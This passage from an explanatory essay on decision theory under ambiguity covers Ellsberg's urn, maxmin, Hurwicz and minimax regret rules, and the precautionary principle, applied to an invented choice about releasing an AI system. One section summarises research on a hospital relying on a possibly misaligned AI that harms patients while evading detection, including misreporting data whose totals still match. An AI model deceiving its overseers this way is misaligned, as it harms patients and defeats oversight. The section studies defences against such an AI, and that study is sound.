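- They could narrow their range to between 60% and 80% after refusing the first bet, and so accept the second. But refusing a bet isn't evidence about the weather.
- They could plan to accept the second bet if they refuse the first. Elga replies that, for someone who cares only about money, the second bet has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered them the first.

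He concludes that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person should handle a series of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the maxmin rule, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected value. One good defence of it in this case is that someone who already holds the first bet can turn a possible loss into a certain $5 by adding the second, so the rule favours adding it. Someone who foresees this will also take the first bet. Elga's argument is stronger against rules that merely permit a person to refuse both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed such a rule and accepted that it permits this.

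### Ellsberg's urn

In his 1961 paper, Daniel Ellsberg used a second thought experiment to challenge the sure-thing principle directly. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Probability of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $66.67 |
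| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 to $100 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet whose odds they know.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that

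P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves black more likely than red. The choices also break the sure-thing principle. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a $100 prize added if the ball is yellow, and adding the same prize to both bets shouldn't reverse anyone's preference.

These choices may be mistakes, like errors in arithmetic. One test is whether people still want to make them after someone has explained how they conflict with the axioms. Ellsberg reported that several people who knew the axioms well still wanted to, including Savage.

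### How much an exact number claims

Elga rejects the view that people should keep every probability that the evidence doesn't exclude, but he describes it fairly. In his example, a stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be odd to insist that the next object has a 54% chance of being toothpaste, or any other exact chance, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would be no better able to choose a figure. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls such imprecise probabilities "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

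Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information, any choice of starting probabilities is arbitrary. They think it is more rational to admit this than to pretend to know enough to choose. The developer is in a similar position, because it arrived at 0.00735 by giving both teams an equal say and averaging their weights, and it based neither decision on evidence about the AI system.

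Supporters of exact probabilities can reply that giving a single number doesn't have to hide how little someone knows, because the evidence behind the number affects how readily they would revise it. A person may give heads a probability of 50% both for a coin they have tossed thousands of times and for a bent coin they have never tossed. If ten heads then come up in a row, they should barely change the first probability but might change the second a good deal. This is a good answer when more evidence is coming, but it doesn't help someone who must bet on the next toss, because the two bets have the same expected value.

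### Learning that the ball is not yellow

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use the same urn to argue that anyone who defends Ellsberg's choices must also defend much stranger ones when new information arrives.

A person using the maxmin rule plans to bet on black or yellow, which is worth $66.67 however many black balls there are, rather than on red or yellow, whose worst case is $33.33. Then they learn that the ball isn't yellow. The usual way to update a set of probabilities is to apply Bayes' rule to each one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. If there are b black balls, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + b), which is between 1/3 and 1, while the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst case for red is still $33.33, but the worst case for black is $0, so the person switches to red.

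They could have foreseen this. Both original bets win if the ball is yellow, so the choice between them matters only if it isn't, and in that case the person prefers red. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency, and it can cost money. Suppose the person can have the bet on red or yellow for free, or pay $1 to choose between the two bets after hearing whether the ball is yellow. They pay the $1, intending to take the bet on black or yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, they switch to red, and if it is, both bets win. Either way, they end up $1 worse off than with the free bet.

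A more careful person would foresee the switch and try to prevent it by refusing to hear about the ball. Under the maxmin rule, they would pay up to $33 to stay ignorant, the gap between the two worst cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician should be embarrassed to avoid data this way. It would be worse for a developer's safety team to do so.

The person could instead hear the news and keep to the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this makes choices depend on money already spent. Suppose the person can pay to make yellow a winning colour, then hears whether the ball is yellow, and finally bets on red or black. If the price is $30, the best plan under the maxmin rule is to pay and then bet on black, which is worth 66.67 − 30 = $36.67. If the price is $35, the best plan is not to pay and to bet on red, which is worth $33.33. Once the person knows that the ball isn't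 yellow, the final choice is the same in both cases. But a person who keeps to the plan bets on black if they paid the $30 and on red if they didn't pay the $35.

One proposed repair is to discard the probabilities that cause the reversal, here those that assume fewer than 15 black balls in the urn, even though nobody has learned that there are at least 15. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people should change their beliefs because of facts, not to make an earlier plan look right.

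They also have a simpler explanation for Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet on an urn may have filled it to make you lose, so preferring known odds is sensible. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody has fixed the odds. If so, the developer should ask whether anyone could be influencing the odds it faces. Attackers look for weak points in safeguards, so forecast B calls for extra caution. A team that wants the release to go ahead might also lower the weight it gives C.

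Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion haven't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He suggests that people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices. What counts as robust depends on the context, so he thinks they may legitimately break some of the usual rules of consistency. His approach avoids treating a dislike of ambiguity as a matter of taste, but it gives up the consistency that Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider essential to rational choice.

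### The best-looking option

Expected value accounts for unlikely disasters if the calculation includes the harm they would do. Pareschi (2026), in *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction*, makes a version of the common complaint that it ignores them, with examples such as demolishing a building before the final inspection because it is almost certainly clear. But he accepts that an expected-value calculation that included the harm from being wrong would also have favoured waiting. In the invented example, expected value rules out full release at an accident probability of less than 1%.

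A more serious problem is that when estimates contain errors, the option with the highest estimated value will usually turn out worse than its estimate, as Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will on average expect 0.85 and get 0.

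The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), if the true values are 1 apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as originally published, and it is the best option 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the average shortfall is 0.21 and the chosen option is the best one 92% of the time.

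A developer could run into this problem if it tested several versions of a system and released the one with the lowest estimated accident probability. That version may be safer than the others, but it is also the one whose risk the developer is most likely to have underestimated.

The standard correction uses Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards a prior mean, the value the decision-maker would have expected before seeing any results:

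corrected estimate = b × estimate + (1 − b) × prior mean, where b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the estimate and τ is how much the true values vary from one option to another. Precise estimates barely change, because b is close to 1, but b falls towards 0 as the estimates get noisier, until they move almost all the way to the prior mean.

The size of the correction depends heavily on τ, the standard deviation of the prior. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard error of 1, an estimate of 0.85 falls to 0.17 if τ is 0.5, but only to 0.68 if τ is 2. Someone with enough past cases can estimate τ. *SAGE* (2026), which tests changes to an AI system's prompts, fits the prior to results from deployment and finds an average improvement of 1.02% and a τ of 1.88 percentage points. A developer can't estimate τ this way for severe accidents because it has no such record of them.

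Suppose the chosen version has an estimated accident probability of 0.0055, and the developer thinks the errors vary about as much as the true probabilities do, so that b is one half. The corrected probability is then halfway between 0.0055 and the prior mean, and it exceeds the break-even point of 0.0067 if the prior mean is above about 0.0078. With the optimistic team's prior mean of 0.00207, the corrected probability is 0.0038 and full release is still best. With the cautious team's 0.01263, it is 0.0091 and limited release is best. The developer needs a prior to correct the estimate, and the teams disagree about which prior to use.

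*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after someone has selected a winner. The right correction also depends on its purpose, since *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method for estimating the winner's value may not be the best for limiting the loss from choosing the wrong option.

Any rule that picks the option with the best estimate tends to pick one that has been overestimated, so the optimiser's curse isn't a reason to prefer a different decision rule. A maxmin rule, for example, would favour options whose worst cases are worse than estimated. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged when all the options have the same prior mean and equally noisy estimates. It matters most when one option is much better understood than another, as holding is in the example, where its value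 is exactly 0.

### When the rarest outcomes decide

So far we have assumed that every severe accident causes a loss of 10,000 units. Real accidents vary in size, and we know least about the largest. Suppose that forecast B is right and a loss of 10,000 units has a probability of 0.002. Suppose also that a loss twice as large is half as likely, one four times as large is a quarter as likely, and so on. Each size then lowers the expected value of full release by 20 units and that of limited release by 2, so the best option depends on how many sizes the developer includes.

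| Accident sizes included | Full release | Limited release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 38 | Full release |
| 3 | 40 | 34 | Full release |
| 4 | 20 | 32 | Limited release |
| 21 | −320 | −2 | Holding |

The twenty-first size is a loss of about 10 billion units and has a probability of about one in 500 million under full release. No forecaster's record could support that probability, but including it changes the best option from limited release to holding. If the list never ends, the expected loss from either release is infinite.

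The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can make the expected benefit of protecting people from catastrophe infinite. The analysis would then imply that society should give up almost everything it has today to protect them. He called this result the dismal theorem. It arises partly because people estimate future warming from limited data, so they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread as well as where the centre is. When they average over the possible spreads, extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman also assumed that losing a little more consumption hurts more as people get poorer, without any limit as consumption approaches zero.

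Weitzman recognised that nobody would accept that advice literally. Capping the loss, perhaps by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, makes the answer finite again, but the answer then depends on a cap that is very hard to justify.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only in special conditions, where the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough, and the harm from them grows fast enough, to make the expected harm infinite. He didn't find convincing evidence that climate change meets these conditions. He also pointed out that a society that weighed harm this way would have to spend without limit to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, for example by an asteroid, and people don't behave like that.

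Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity but not the sensitivity to rare outcomes. The recommendation in the table changes twice even though every number is finite. Abandoning expected value wouldn't solve this either, because someone using a worst-case rule would still have to decide how bad the worst case is. Charles Jones's calculations of acceptable extinction risk avoid the problem by treating extinction as a finite loss, and anyone who uses a similar method has to defend the size of the loss they choose.

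### What each side has to accept

If a developer treats the pooled number like any other probability, its choice may depend on how the teams' weights are pooled, which the evidence doesn't settle. Averaging the weights favours limited release, while geometric pooling favours full release. Savage's axioms don't favour either method, because both sets of pooled weights satisfy them. The weights of a team that gave forecast C a one-in-a-million chance for no reason would satisfy them too. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

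A developer that keeps a set of probabilities has to decide which ones to include. If it gives C a weight between 0.05 and 0.40, it has replaced one exact number with two. If it allows every weight between 0 and 1, no ordinary test result can narrow the range, because for any result there is some starting weight high enough to leave C likely. Using a set also makes it harder to reward experts for honesty. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) relies on a theorem that no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper, so none always gives experts their best expected score for reporting exactly what they believe.

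If the developer also dislikes ambiguity, as people do in Ellsberg's examples, it may have to abandon its plans, avoid information or let past spending affect its choices. These problems could arise if it plans to run more tests and reconsider the release, but not if it decides once and learns nothing further. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a one-off choice is often a simplified picture of a longer series of choices.

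## Choosing from a set of forecasts without weighting them

A developer that doesn't want to treat 0.00735 as a known probability, like the odds at roulette, can use the set of all probability assignments it isn't willing to rule out. Each option then has a range of expected values, and the developer needs a rule for choosing between these ranges. The best-known rules mostly agree when the probabilities lie between the two teams' forecasts, but they disagree once someone adds a more pessimistic forecast or another option.

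### What goes into the set

An obvious set for the developer to use contains both teams' weights and every mixture of them. The accident probability under full release then ranges from 0.00207 to 0.01263. This makes full release worth between −26.3 and 79.3 units and limited release between 27.4 and 37.9, while holding is still worth 0.

This range only reflects how much these two teams disagree. If the developer had hired two optimistic teams, the range would be much narrower, although nobody would know any more about the AI system. To avoid depending on its choice of teams, the developer could allow any weights on forecasts A, B and C. The accident probability could then be anything from 0.0001 to 0.03.

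A set can also come from a gap in the evidence. Suppose forecast A relies on two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, the probability is 0.01, which is above the break-even point of 0.0067. Engineers who have only tested each safeguard separately can't tell which is right, so they would have to allow for the whole range. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) deals with sets that arise when analysts don't know how their uncertain inputs depend on one another.

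With plenty of data, statisticians can calculate a confidence set, using a method that captures the true value at least, say, 95% of the time. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, study choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the values in such a set, ignoring all values outside it. They measure losses on a scale from 0 to 1 and compare the recommended action with a safe default that has a known loss, c. A decision-maker who departs from the default only when the action's worst loss in the 95% set is no more than c has an expected loss of at most c + 0.05 × (1 − c).

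That guarantee is weak when the possible harm is very large. In the choice between full release and holding, a release has a loss of 0 without an accident and 1 with one, and holding has a loss of 0.01. The guarantee limits the expected loss to about 0.06, but in the example's units the expected value could still be almost 500 below that of holding. The developer also has no record of severe accidents from which to calculate a confidence set, although it could calculate one for frequent failures, such as users getting round a safeguard.

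### Discarding options

The developer may be able to discard some options without saying which probability in the set is right. There are three common rules for this:

- **Interval dominance:** discard an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.
- **Maximality:** discard an option if one other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.
- **E-admissibility,** which Isaac Levi developed: keep an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set.

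Across the teams' range of accident probabilities, all three rules discard holding and keep both kinds of release, because limited release is worth at least 27.4 units and holding is worth 0. Full release is best when the accident probability is below 0.0067, and limited release is best when it is higher.

The developer can confirm that limited release beats holding across the whole range by checking only its two ends. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that if one option is at least as good as another under every listed forecast, it is also at least as good under every mixture of those forecasts. Removing forecasts from the list preserves this ranking, but adding forecasts can change it.

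The three rules sometimes lead to different choices. Troffaes (2007) compares them in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, using six bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value if heads is 28% likely | Expected value if heads is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
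| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Interval dominance removes only bet 4, which has an expected value of at most 2.30, while bet 5 always pays 2.35. Maximality also removes bet 6, because bet 1 is better at every probability in the range. E-admissibility removes bet 5 as well, because bet 2 is better if the probability of heads is 35% or less and bet 3 is better if it is higher.

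E-admissibility depends on mixtures of the forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves. Bet 2 is best at 28% and bet 1 is best at 70%. Bet 3 is best only from 40% to about 67%, so someone who checked only the two ends would wrongly discard it. Similarly, a compromise such as limited release may be best only for people whose views lie between the extremes.

Bet 5 has the best worst case of the six, and some people would choose it for that reason. Troffaes argues against it by pointing out that picking at random, with a 20% chance of taking bet 2 and an 80% chance of taking bet 3, gives an expected payment of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than bet 5's worst case. This argument is convincing if random choice is acceptable. But Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, counts a random choice as an option only if the decision-maker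 could really use it, and notes that health services often can't. If a company drew lots to decide how to release an AI system, it would find that hard to defend after an accident.

Under all three rules, as people learn more and the set of probabilities shrinks, the list of surviving options can only stay the same or get shorter. But more than one option often survives, as here, and the developer still has to choose. Levi proposed comparing the worst cases of only the surviving options. This leads to bet 3 instead of bet 5 in the coin example, and to limited release in the AI example.

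### The best worst case

The maxmin rule applies the worst-case test to every option from the start. The developer finds each option's lowest expected value across the set, and chooses the option for which this is highest. If S is the set of probabilities, then

maxmin value of a = the minimum, over all p in S, of Σ p(s) × u(s, a).

On the teams' range, this is −26.3 for full release, 27.4 for limited release and 0 for holding, so the developer should choose limited release.

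*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave this rule a foundation like the one Savage gave expected value. It too started with a person's choices and listed axioms, most of which are standard. The important differences concern mixtures of options, such as tossing a coin to decide between two bets.

In the usual theory, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after mixing both with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in all circumstances. They call this condition certainty-independence and think people find it easier to accept because a mixture with a sure thing is easier to picture. They also require uncertainty aversion, a condition from Schmeidler's earlier work. Under this condition, if a person finds two options equally good, they must find a mixture of them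 at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's urn, which holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, shows why mixing (choosing between options at random) might help. A $100 bet on red is worth nothing in the worst case, when the urn has no red balls, and a bet on black is worth nothing if it has no black balls. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the proportion, so a person who doesn't know the proportion may reasonably prefer the coin to naming a colour.

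Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people satisfy the axioms exactly when they choose as if they had a set of probabilities and applied the maxmin rule to it. Unless a person is indifferent between all options, their choices determine the set uniquely. However, like Savage's axioms, these do not involve evidence, so a person could satisfy them by using the teams' range or by allowing every accident probability from 0 to 1.

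The main objection to maxmin is that it ranks options only by their worst case. In the example, the cautious team's forecast gives the worst case for every release. If the optimistic team found strong evidence against C and cut its accident probability from 0.00207 to 0.0005, the maxmin values and the developer's choice would stay the same. Iskandar thinks the rule suits a regulator that needs a conclusion to hold under every probability the evidence allows, but warns that it can be too conservative if the set is broad or contains extreme probabilities. A developer that intends to run more tests also risks dynamic inconsistency, the reversal of plans that Al-Najjar and Weinstein described.

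### Mixing the worst case with the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which gives some weight to the best case. If η is the weight on the worst case, then

Hurwicz value = η × lowest expected value + (1 − η) × highest expected value.

When η is 1, this is the same as maxmin. When η is 0, only the best case counts. On the teams' range, the values are

- full release: −26.3η + 79.3(1 − η) = 79.3 − 105.6η
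- limited release: 27.4η + 37.9(1 − η) = 37.9 − 10.5η.

These are equal when η is about 0.44. A developer should choose limited release if it puts more weight than this on the worst case, and full release if it puts less.

Linear pooling also had to give the cautious team a 44% share to favour limited release. The figures match because both kinds of release do worst on the cautious team's weights and best on the optimistic team's, so giving the worst case a weight of 0.44 produces the same totals as giving the cautious team a 44% share. The developer has avoided stating how likely the cautious team is to be right, but has had to choose another number that has the same effect. The two methods would differ only if the list included an option that did best when C was right, such as a product for responding to AI accidents.

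No test result can determine what value of η the developer should use. Iskandar says the context of the decision has to justify the value, and *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* treats the choice among all such rules as depending on how much ambiguity the decision-maker will tolerate.

### The smallest regret

An option's regret under a forecast is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the forecasts is smallest. Savage discussed the rule in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which also contains his axioms for expected value.

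| | Regret on the optimistic team's weights | Regret on the cautious team's weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Limited release | 41.4 | 0 | 41.4 |
| Holding | 79.3 | 27.4 | 79.3 |

Limited release has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule agrees with maxmin. But under this rule, unlike maxmin, a lower accident probability from the optimistic team can change the choice. If that probability fell to 0.0005, limited release would have a regret of 55.5 under that team's forecast, and the developer should choose full release instead.

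The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in public policy, especially medicine. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009), he shows that it can lead to giving different treatments to similar patients. Suppose a standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures between 30% and 80%. Under maxmin, everyone gets the standard treatment. When a share δ of patients gets the new treatment, the regret is 30(1 − δ) percentage points if it cures 80% and 20δ if it cures 30%. These are equal when δ is 0.6, so giving the new treatment to 60% of patients limits the maximum regret to 12 points, compared with 20 if everyone gets it and 30 if nobody does.

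An AI developer can't simply copy this by releasing the system to 60% of its users, because cutting the number of users may not cut the risk in proportion. A bad medical treatment harms only the patients who receive it, whereas a severe AI accident might need only one determined user and could harm people who never used the system.

### Adding a forecast

The two teams' range contains no accident probability above 0.04, the point at which holding becomes better than limited release. The earlier forecast about interacting copies of the AI system, here called forecast D, would change this. It gives full release an accident probability of 0.1 and limited release 0.01.

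| Expected value under | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 99 | 80 | −200 | −900 |
| Limited release | 39.9 | 38 | 10 | −60 |
| Holding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer allows every possible weighting of these four forecasts, it can no longer rule out holding, because holding is best if D is right. All three options are permissible under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility.

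Maxmin now selects holding, whose worst value is 0, compared with −60 for limited release and −900 for full release. Minimax regret still selects limited release, whose largest regret is 60, under D. The largest regret is 99 for holding, which forgoes that much value if A is right, and 900 for full release.

| Probabilities in the set | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of the two teams' weights | Limited | Limited | Full if η is below 0.44, otherwise limited |
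| Any weights on A, B and C | Limited | Limited | Full if η is below 0.22, otherwise limited |
| Any weights on A, B, C and D | Hold | Limited | Full if η is below 0.07, limited up to 0.40, then hold |

Minimax regret is less sensitive than maxmin to the added forecast. The choice under maxmin switches from limited release to holding once the list includes an accident probability above 0.04, while under minimax regret the threshold is about 0.14. Under either rule, someone who wants to stop the release can do so by getting a forecast with a high enough accident probability onto the list.

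A person who gives D one chance in a million and a person who gives it one in three get the same result, provided they both leave it in the set. This follows from refusing to use weights, and it seems too serious a drawback when some forecasts in the set are much better supported than others.

A compromise is to limit D's weight without fixing it. Suppose the developer allows D at most 10% and any weights on the other three. In the worst case, C gets the remaining 90%, so the accident probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.037. Limited release is then worth 3 units, and maxmin favours it again. If the limit is 15%, the worst accident probability is 0.0405 and maxmin favours holding. The choice changes at a limit of about 14%. People who disagree about D would probably disagree about this limit too, but they might agree that it should be well below 14%, or well above it.

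### Adding an option

A different weakness of minimax regret is that the choice can depend on options that nobody takes. If D is left out again and someone proposes releasing the system without safeguards, that option would be worth 260 units under A, 200 under B and −1,000 under C. The regrets would then be as follows.

| | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret | Largest regret before the new option |
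|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 161 | 120 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Limited release | 220 | 162 | 0 | 220 | 59 |
| Holding | 260 | 200 | 10 | 260 | 99 |
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 0 | 1,010 | 1,010 | – |

Under minimax regret, the developer now chooses full release instead of limited release, even though it has learned nothing about the options it already had. It rejects the new option, which has by far the largest regret. The same switch happens if the developer uses only the teams' range. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised the rule for this kind of behaviour in 1954.

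A defender could reply that regret compares an option with the available alternatives, so it should change when more become available. This is consistent, but it leaves the rule open to manipulation. A manager who wants a full release could change the regrets by also proposing a reckless release without safeguards, knowing that the board will reject it. The discarding rules would not remove that proposal, because it is the best option under both A and B. The developer would have to exclude it for another reason, such as illegality.

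Maxmin and Hurwicz don't have this problem, since each option's value depends only on its own range. A new option can rank first under these rules, but it can't change the order of the others. A developer therefore has some reason to prefer minimax regret if it's worried about people adding far-fetched forecasts, and reason to prefer maxmin if it's worried about people adding reckless options.

### The precautionary principle

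Public debate about uncertain dangers refers more often to the precautionary principle than to any of these formulas. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, they shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but gives no guidance on what to do. Stronger versions of the principle require anyone proposing a risky activity to show that it is safe. The principle is best understood as a family of rules, the strictest of which resemble maxmin.

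The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), asks when people should choose by the worst case. He takes three conditions from John Rawls's work on justice:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.

Gardiner adds that the possible outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block a decision by inventing a disaster.

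The developer arguably has no reliable probabilities and may well consider a severe accident unacceptable. But it cares a lot about the gains, since it would lose 40 or 100 units of benefit by holding the system back. It also has to decide whether D is realistic. Engineers who have seen copies of an AI system interact badly in practice would probably keep D in the set of forecasts, while others might call it speculation. Gardiner's conditions are a sensible guide to when maxmin is appropriate, but people who disagree about D can disagree about whether this case meets them.

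The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including inaction, because there are risks on all sides. Keeping a useful drug off the market can kill people, just as selling a dangerous one can. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

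The invented example hides this difficulty because holding is worth 0 under every forecast. Suppose we add a forecast E, in which a competitor responds to the delay by releasing a less safe system, making holding worth −100. Suppose also that limited release would prevent this. The worst value for holding is then −100 and the worst for limited release is still −60, so maxmin favours limited release even with D included. A developer that uses a worst-case rule should therefore look as hard for ways caution could go wrong as for ways release could.

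Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), arguing that a precaution should be proportional to the threat. He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution mustn't also forbid it. If the mere possibility of D is enough to rule out limited release, then the mere possibility of E is enough to rule out holding, and the developer has to demand better evidence before it counts either threat. Efficiency means choosing the remaining precaution that gives up the least. If C meets the standard of evidence but D and E don't, both limited release and holding would avoid the expected loss from full release, and limited release gives up less.

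Steel's version doesn't forbid everything, and it gives the developer a reason not to hold the system back when a less burdensome precaution would be enough. But its recommendations depend mostly on the standard of evidence used to decide which forecasts count, and the developer's two teams might well disagree about that standard.

### Relying on an AI that may be hostile

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) use best and worst cases to study how far to rely on an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its designer's. Their main example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. A hospital knows what share of each group of patients the treatment helps, but not which patients, and it could let an AI choose whom to treat. An aligned AI would help as many patients as possible, while a misaligned one would do as much harm as it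 could without being detected.

The two economists don't put a probability on misalignment. For each way of using the AI, they calculate one payoff with an aligned AI and the most helpful possible patient data, and another with a misaligned AI and data that let it do the most harm. They keep the pairs in which the hospital couldn't raise one payoff without lowering the other, and call these the risk-reward frontier. The hospital can choose a point on the frontier by putting a Hurwicz weight on the worst case.

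Suppose a treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500. Each patient helped counts as 1 and each patient harmed as −1. If the AI has unrestricted information and the hospital lets it treat 400 people, the best result is 400 and the worst is −400. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst result and 3/8 on the best, this option scores −100, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody, which scores 0.

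Fudenberg and Liang conclude that limiting the number of treatments reduces a hospital's exposure to a misaligned AI but doesn't improve the trade-off in relying on it. With unrestricted information, the hospital still loses one unit in the worst case for every unit it gains in the best case.

Restricting the AI's data can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the hospital gives the AI enough data to identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not enough to identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. The AI treats 150 people. In the best case, all 150 benefit, for a result of 150. In the worst case, 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, for a result of −50. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss, and with the same weight of 5/8 on the worst case, using the AI is worth 25.

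The restriction is deliberately lopsided, because information about who would certainly be harmed is most useful to a misaligned AI. In a group where the treatment usually works, the hospital should reverse the restriction, because it would treat most people anyway and needs the AI to find the few it shouldn't treat.

Fudenberg and Liang also ask which groups of patients a hospital should leave to the AI. In their example, the treatment helps 44% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and 10% of older patients. As the hospital puts more weight on the worst case, it should stop using the AI first for the oldest group, at a weight of about 0.56 calculated from their formulas, then for the middle group at about 0.71, and finally for the youngest at about 0.90. The AI is safest to use where the known success rate is close to half. Among the oldest patients, a misaligned AI could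 choose people of whom 90% would be harmed, even if its data told it nothing about them.

The original version of the paper shows why the hospital should fix the number of treatments in advance. In that version, the AI reports how patients' characteristics relate to their need for treatment, and the hospital treats everyone who seems at least 50% likely to need it (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025). Suppose 40 patients out of 100 need treatment. A misaligned AI could report that two thirds of the other 60 need it and that nobody else does. That total matches the 40 the hospital expects, so the hospital wouldn't notice the lie and would treat 60 people who don't need it. If the hospital had decided beforehand to treat only 40 people, the AI could have misdirected at most 40 treatments.

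Here too, the Hurwicz weight works much like a probability. If the best and worst cases were the only possibilities, a hospital that put a weight of 5/8 on the worst case would make the same choices as one that gave the worst case a probability of 5/8. But the hospital can draw the frontier before anyone chooses a weight. People who disagree about whether the AI is misaligned can still agree that, for the 900 patients, unrestricted information offers one unit of gain for each unit at risk, while restricted information offers three.

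Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that in their model the AI is either completely aligned or completely hostile, the hospital decides only once, and the data are always helpful when the AI is aligned and harmful when it isn't. Their worst case is also unusually easy to calculate, because the hospital knows each group's success rate and can't lose more than one unit per patient. The AI developer has no such limit, and its worst case for limited release falls from 10 units to −60 if it accepts forecast D.

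## Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

Expected value treats the weights on the forecasts as fully reliable, while the maxmin rule, which judges each option by its worst case, ignores them. Many people would want something in between. For example, a developer might think the cautious team is probably wrong but not be sure enough to risk a severe accident. It could keep the weights but mark down options on which the teams disagree, or consider a wider range of forecasts when it has more to lose.

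### A second layer of weights

Suppose the developer thinks the cautious team has a 0.3 probability of being right and the optimistic team 0.7. Full release then has an expected value of 0.7 × 79.3 + 0.3 × (−26.3) = 47.6, which is higher than the 34.8 for limited release. But there is a 30% chance that the cautious team is right, in which case limited release would have the higher expected value.

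The economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that takes account of this spread. The value of an option is

V = Σ μ(p) × φ(expected value of the option under p), summed over every p in the set.

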